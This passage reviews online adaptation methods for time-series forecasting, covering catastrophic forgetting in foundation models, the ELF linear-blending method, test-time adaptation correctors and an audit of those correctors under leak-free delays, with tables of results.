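Time-series foundation models are trained on many large datasets and can then forecast new series without further training. *Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM have architectures based on language models and were trained on billions of data points. TTM is a much smaller network designed for time series, and VisionTS was trained on images instead of time series. Users normally leave the weights of such models fixed, because frequent retraining takes a lot of computation and can cause forgetting.

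Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time Series Foundation Models Susceptible to Catastrophic Forgetting?*, measured this forgetting. The paper's first version, from October 2025, covered only TimesFM. They fine-tuned the model on a synthetic dataset of four sine waves (D1), then on one of three waves with other periods (D2). The mean absolute error on D1 rose from 0.15 to 1.60, while the error on D2 fell from 1.27 to 0.08. In a second test, with two datasets of ten waves each (D3 and D4), the error on D3 rose from 0.56 to 0.76.

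The large increase in error on D1 depended on the learning rate, which was $10^{-4}$. At $10^{-6}$, TimesFM learned D2 even better, with an error of 0.05, and its error on D1 fell slightly. The second pair, D3 and D4, showed more of a trade-off. At $10^{-5}$, the error on D4 was 0.39 and TimesFM forgot some of D3, while at $10^{-6}$ it forgot nothing but the error on D4 was 0.48.

The later version, retitled *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, compares TimesFM 2.0 and two sizes of Chronos with Samformer, a small transformer trained from scratch. Each model trained in sequence on either D1 to D4 or four energy datasets (residential, photovoltaic, industrial, then wind). The table gives average forgetting on the first three datasets and final error on the last, both in root-mean-square error. Karaouli and colleagues call the first measure backward transfer, but positive values here mean forgetting.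 Each cell shows the result for plain sequential training, then for Dark Experience Replay, the method that DER++ extends.

| Model (parameters) | Forgetting, synthetic | Error on D4 | Forgetting, energy | Error on wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samformer (100,000) | 2.04 / 0.15 | 1.20 / 2.09 | 0.45 / 0.02 | 1.23 / 1.38 |
| TimesFM 2.0 (500 million) | 0.77 / 0.08 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.25 / −0.03 | 1.25 / 1.31 |
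| Chronos-base (120 million) | 1.54 / 0.01 | 0.71 / 1.18 | 0.33 / −0.05 | 1.27 / 1.26 |
| Chronos-small (28 million) | 0.93 / 0.07 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.52 / −0.04 | 1.34 / 1.23 |

Pretraining did not prevent forgetting, although Samformer forgot the most on the synthetic data. Training on the datasets one after another caused the forgetting, as in McCloskey and Cohen's experiments with sums. TimesFM's final average error was 1.13 after sequential training, compared with 0.58 when it trained at each stage on all the synthetic datasets seen so far.

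Replay removed nearly all the forgetting, but it raised the error on the newest dataset in six of eight cases. A live forecaster is scored on current data, so in those cases replay would have increased its error unless the old data came back. The tables have no results for the pretrained models before fine-tuning, so they show how much the models lost of what they learned in fine-tuning, but not whether frozen models would have forecast better.

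### ELF: a linear forecaster beside the frozen one

Lee and colleagues keep the foundation model frozen and fit a separate linear forecaster to the stream. They first called the method AdapTS, and Lee and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025 as ELF. The final forecast is a weighted average,

$$\hat y_t=w\,\hat y_t^{\text{frozen}}+(1-w)\,\hat y_t^{\text{linear}}.$$

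In the experiments, ELF updated both parts every 200 steps:

1. It converts the new look-back windows and targets into frequencies and drops the highest ones, which leaves fewer coefficients to fit.
2. It refits the linear forecaster by least squares to all the data so far. Running totals make this possible without storing the old samples.
3. It adjusts $w$ according to the past errors of the two forecasters.

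The third step uses the exponential weighting described earlier for OneNet. A "slow" weight is based on all past losses, and a "fast" weight on only those from the last few updates. A further set of weights favours whichever of the two has worked better. If the fast weight uses five losses, it takes about three updates to favour a forecaster that has become more accurate than the other. At 200 steps per update, that is 600 steps, or 25 days of hourly data, so ELF would respond too slowly to help with short regimes.

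The linear forecaster can't forget in the way a neural network does, because least squares gives the same answer whatever order the data arrive in. But after real drift, it blends the old relation with the new one, as recursive least squares does with a forgetting factor of 1.

Lee and colleagues tested ELF with five foundation models on nine datasets, and it lowered the mean absolute scaled error in every case. At a horizon of 96, the reduction ranged from 5% to 25% on ETTm1 but only from 0.6% to 2.2% on ETTh2. An update added 0.38 seconds on two processors. Fine-tuning TTM online took about 2,500 times as long and gave worse forecasts on the transformer datasets.

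Much of the gain may come from learning about the particular series rather than from adapting to drift. In one example, the weight on Chronos tended to fall over time for most variables, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the linear forecaster learning more about the data.

### Correctors trained by gradient descent

Test-time adaptation means updating a model, or a small module attached to it, with data that arrive while the model is in use. TAFAS, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, attaches one module to the input of a frozen forecaster and another to its output. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives the formula for the output module. For one variable, the corrected forecast is

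$$\tilde y=\hat y+\tanh(\alpha)\,(W\hat y+b),$$

where $\hat y$ is the frozen model's forecast of $H$ steps, $W$ is an $H\times H$ matrix, $b$ is a vector of offsets and $\alpha$ is a gate. When $\alpha=0$, the forecast doesn't change. For a 24-step horizon, $W$ has 576 entries. TAFAS trains its modules on complete answers and on the observed parts of incomplete ones.

*Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025) introduced PETSA, which also corrects inputs and outputs but uses low-rank matrices to reduce the number of parameters. DynaTTA, by Grover and Etemad, changes the inputs. According to *DBCM* (2026), which proposes a newer corrector, DynaTTA sets its adaptation rate based on an estimate of how far the data have shifted. Im and Kwon's *COSA* (2026) corrects only the output. It updates one linear layer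 and a gate, using the original forecast and a short summary of recently observed values.

All four protect the main model but can overwrite their own corrections. Suppose a frozen forecaster uses a coefficient of 0.1 and the corrector adds $c$, so the forecast is $(0.1+c)x$. If the true coefficient jumps to 0.9, the corrector learns $c=0.8$. When the true coefficient returns to 0.1, the frozen model is right again, but the corrector still adds 0.8. Gradient descent changes $c$ exactly as it would change the main coefficient, so with a step size of 0.01, the excess squared error adds up to 32, as in the first section. The frozen model still has the old coefficient, but the system can use it immediately only if something switches the corrector off or gives the frozen forecast more weight.

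### An audit with enforced delays

In October 2026, Fentazi and colleagues tested TAFAS, PETSA, DynaTTA and COSA, modifying the released code to enforce the leak-free rule described earlier. The horizon was 24 steps, and the delay $d$ was 24, 48 or 96. The longer delays also reduced the partial answers available to each method.

Fentazi and colleagues used PatchTST as their main forecaster and trained it with the recipe in COSA's code. They split each series into 25% for training, 5% for validation and 70% for the online test. They trained three copies for each transformer dataset and one for each of the others.

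To test whether two methods differed, they resampled the difference in error at each step 500 times, in blocks of two seasonal periods, and called it significant if the 95% interval excluded zero. The blocks preserve daily dependence, but the intervals may be too narrow if errors stay correlated for longer. With several hundred comparisons, some intervals would also exclude zero by chance.

### The RLS-Bank and the ELF-style corrector

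Fentazi and colleagues compared the four methods with two correctors that need no gradient descent. The first, their RLS-Bank, uses a separate recursive least squares filter to correct each variable at each forecast step. Each filter combines the frozen forecast, a constant, and the latest observation and seasonal-naive forecast, both with the last day's average subtracted. At the start, each filter reproduces the frozen forecast.

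The bank runs six filters with forgetting factors from 0.99 to 1 and takes the median of their forecasts and the frozen model's forecast. If the frozen forecast is 10 and the filters give 12, 12.5, 13, 13, 14 and 400, the result is 13. The badly wrong forecast of 400 has no more effect than a forecast of 15 would. But the result is still 13 if the frozen forecast was right, because all six filters gave higher values.

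An alternative is to use the filter with the lowest past error, but this is risky because the delay means that a failing filter is detected late. With DLinear as the main forecaster, this rule's mean squared error was 2.75 on ETTh2 and 10.52 on Weather, compared with 1.17 and 0.80 for the median. On ECL, where the fastest filter was best throughout, the rule did about 10% better than the median. A system that chooses among stored regimes by their past errors faces the same delay, unless it can use partial answers.

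The second corrector is modelled on ELF, but it updates at every step, skips the conversion to frequencies and weights each forecaster by the inverse of its recent error. The computation it needs grows quickly with the number of variables, so Fentazi and colleagues did not run it on ECL or Traffic.

### Results at the minimum delay

The table gives mean squared errors for $d=24$, the shortest delay without leakage.

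| Method | ETTm1 | ETTh2 | Weather | ECL | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1.801 | 1.120 | 1.043 | 71.836 | 2.574 |
| Seasonal-naive | 0.963 | 1.484 | 1.768 | 6.456 | 0.783 |
| Frozen PatchTST | 1.524 | 1.373 | 0.655 | 4.755 | 0.413 |
| TAFAS | 1.403 | 1.386 | 0.656 | 4.807 | 0.412 |
| PETSA | 1.502 | 1.441 | 0.787 | 6.622 | 0.460 |
| DynaTTA | 0.617 | 1.488 | 0.697 | 5.456 | – |
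| COSA | 1.024 | 1.734 | 0.648 | 5.525 | 0.412 |
| RLS-Bank | 0.661 | 1.508 | 0.624 | 4.758 | 0.410 |
| ELF-style corrector | 0.562 | 1.065 | 0.610 | – | – |

On ETTm1, all four published methods improved on the frozen model. DynaTTA reduced the error by 60%. PETSA reduced it by 1.5%, and this reduction was significant for only one of its three trained copies. TAFAS, PETSA and COSA did worse than the seasonal-naive forecast. The RLS-Bank beat those three, and the ELF-style corrector beat all four published methods.

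The linear part of the ELF-style corrector did better still on its own, with an error of 0.515. It doesn't use PatchTST and gives all past data equal weight. This suggests that the frozen model's main problem on ETTm1 was having learned too little from the first quarter of the series. Tracking a changing relation was probably less important.

On the other four datasets, the only significant improvement by any published method at this delay was TAFAS's 0.5% on Traffic. On ECL, all four methods did significantly worse than the frozen model, by 1% (TAFAS) to 39% (PETSA). PETSA was also significantly worse on the other three datasets, including by 20% on Weather and 11% on Traffic.

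No method significantly beat persistence on ETTh2. The ELF-style corrector had the lowest error, but it significantly beat the frozen model for only two of the three copies. Fentazi and colleagues describe the RLS-Bank as tied with the frozen model there, but by their own intervals it was significantly worse for one copy.

Some of the harm depended on settings. Fentazi and colleagues reran TAFAS and COSA on one copy for each transformer dataset, using the settings in the methods' released scripts instead of the code's defaults. On ETTh2, this lowered COSA's error from 1.529 to 1.236, the same as the frozen model's. On ETTm1, it raised COSA's error from 1.033 to 1.184, which removed some of its improvement over the frozen model.

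The correctors also differed greatly in speed. On the transformer datasets, the RLS-Bank took 0.056 milliseconds per step on one processor core, while DynaTTA took about 140 to 160 milliseconds per update. DynaTTA's error on ETTm1 was 7% lower than the RLS-Bank's, but this advantage disappeared at longer delays.

### Longer delays

On ETTh2, several correctors that did not help at shorter delays increased the error at longer ones. At a delay of 96 hours, COSA's error was 2.130 and the RLS-Bank's was 1.746, both significantly above the frozen model's 1.373. PETSA and DynaTTA were also significantly worse than the frozen model in the one copy tested. The ELF-style corrector gave more weight to the frozen forecast as its linear part got worse, and its error of 1.333 was about the same as the frozen model's. The RLS-Bank could not do this, because only one of its seven votes comes from the frozen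 forecast.

On ETTm1, by contrast, COSA's error fell from 1.024 to 0.901 when the delay rose from 24 to 48 steps. With the default settings, the longer delay removed all 1,951 of its updates on partial answers. This suggests that those updates were increasing the error, and that learning from partial answers is not always better than waiting for complete ones.

### Leakage favours short memories

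Fentazi and colleagues also ran simple correctors with leakage, on main forecasters they had trained with their own recipe. One corrector adds a running average of past errors to each forecast. On ETTh2 with PatchTST, removing the leakage raised its error by 110%, from 0.63 to 1.32. It appeared to beat persistence only with leakage. The 110% figure doesn't apply to the four published methods, which they did not run with leakage.

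Their results for single RLS filters show how leakage can mislead a designer about the filter's memory. The table gives mean squared errors on ETTm1 with PatchTST.

| Forgetting factor | Approximate memory | With leakage | Without leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.458 | 0.806 |
| 0.995 | 200 steps | 0.525 | 0.712 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.604 | 0.651 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 steps | 0.621 | 0.647 |
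| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 0.642 | 0.651 |
| 1 | Everything | 0.650 | 0.656 |

The filter with the shortest memory scores best with leakage but worst without it. The filter that keeps everything scores worst with leakage, but without it, its error is only about 1% higher than the best setting's. A designer who relied on the leaky scores would therefore choose a filter that forgets too quickly. The best memory length also depends on the stream. On ETTh2 with DLinear, a memory of about 1,000 steps did best without leakage, and keeping everything raised the error by about 6%. These results don't address whether to recall an old regime when it returns.

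### Why other studies report gains

Several papers from 2026 report improvements from test-time adaptation. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction* presents CoRE, which lets the corrections for different variables affect one another. With DLinear, adding CoRE to TAFAS lowered the mean squared error by an average of 4.5% compared with TAFAS alone, over six datasets and four horizons. This figure does not show how much the combination improves on a frozen model.

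*Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FAC, which corrects forecasts in the frequency domain. On ETTh1, the errors of TAFAS, PETSA and FAC differed by less than 2% in 11 of 12 combinations of main forecaster and horizon. In the other, PatchTST at 720 steps, TAFAS's error was 4% lower than FAC's. Differences this small are hard to interpret without intervals like those in the audit.

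The tests also use different horizons, 96 to 720 steps in the CoRE and FAC papers and 24 in the audit. In the CoRE paper, TAFAS has an error of 0.230 on ETTh2 at 96 steps, about a sixth of its error in the audit at the shorter horizon. The scores evidently come from different stretches of data or different scaling, so they are not comparable. Fentazi and colleagues also say that none of the papers on FAC or the four audited methods varied the delay, included a corrector like the RLS-Bank, or reported naive forecasts under a leak-free rule.

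The audit ran the methods with settings that their designers did not choose for its unusual split or for a 24-step horizon. That is a more plausible explanation for its negative results than the split itself, since training on only 25% of each series should leave the correctors more errors to fix. How the main forecaster was trained mattered even more. On ECL, a frozen PatchTST scored 119.6 with the auditors' training recipe and 4.8 with the one from COSA's code.

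The audit tested the published methods on only one deep network and did not include FSNet or any other method that updates the main forecaster, so it doesn't show that freezing is better than updating. Leak-free tests by Li and colleagues showed that updating all of PatchTST's weights can reduce its error when the learning rates are tuned for each dataset. The audited correctors ran with fixed settings, so a fair comparison would need to tune both the correctors and the full updates on the same stream.
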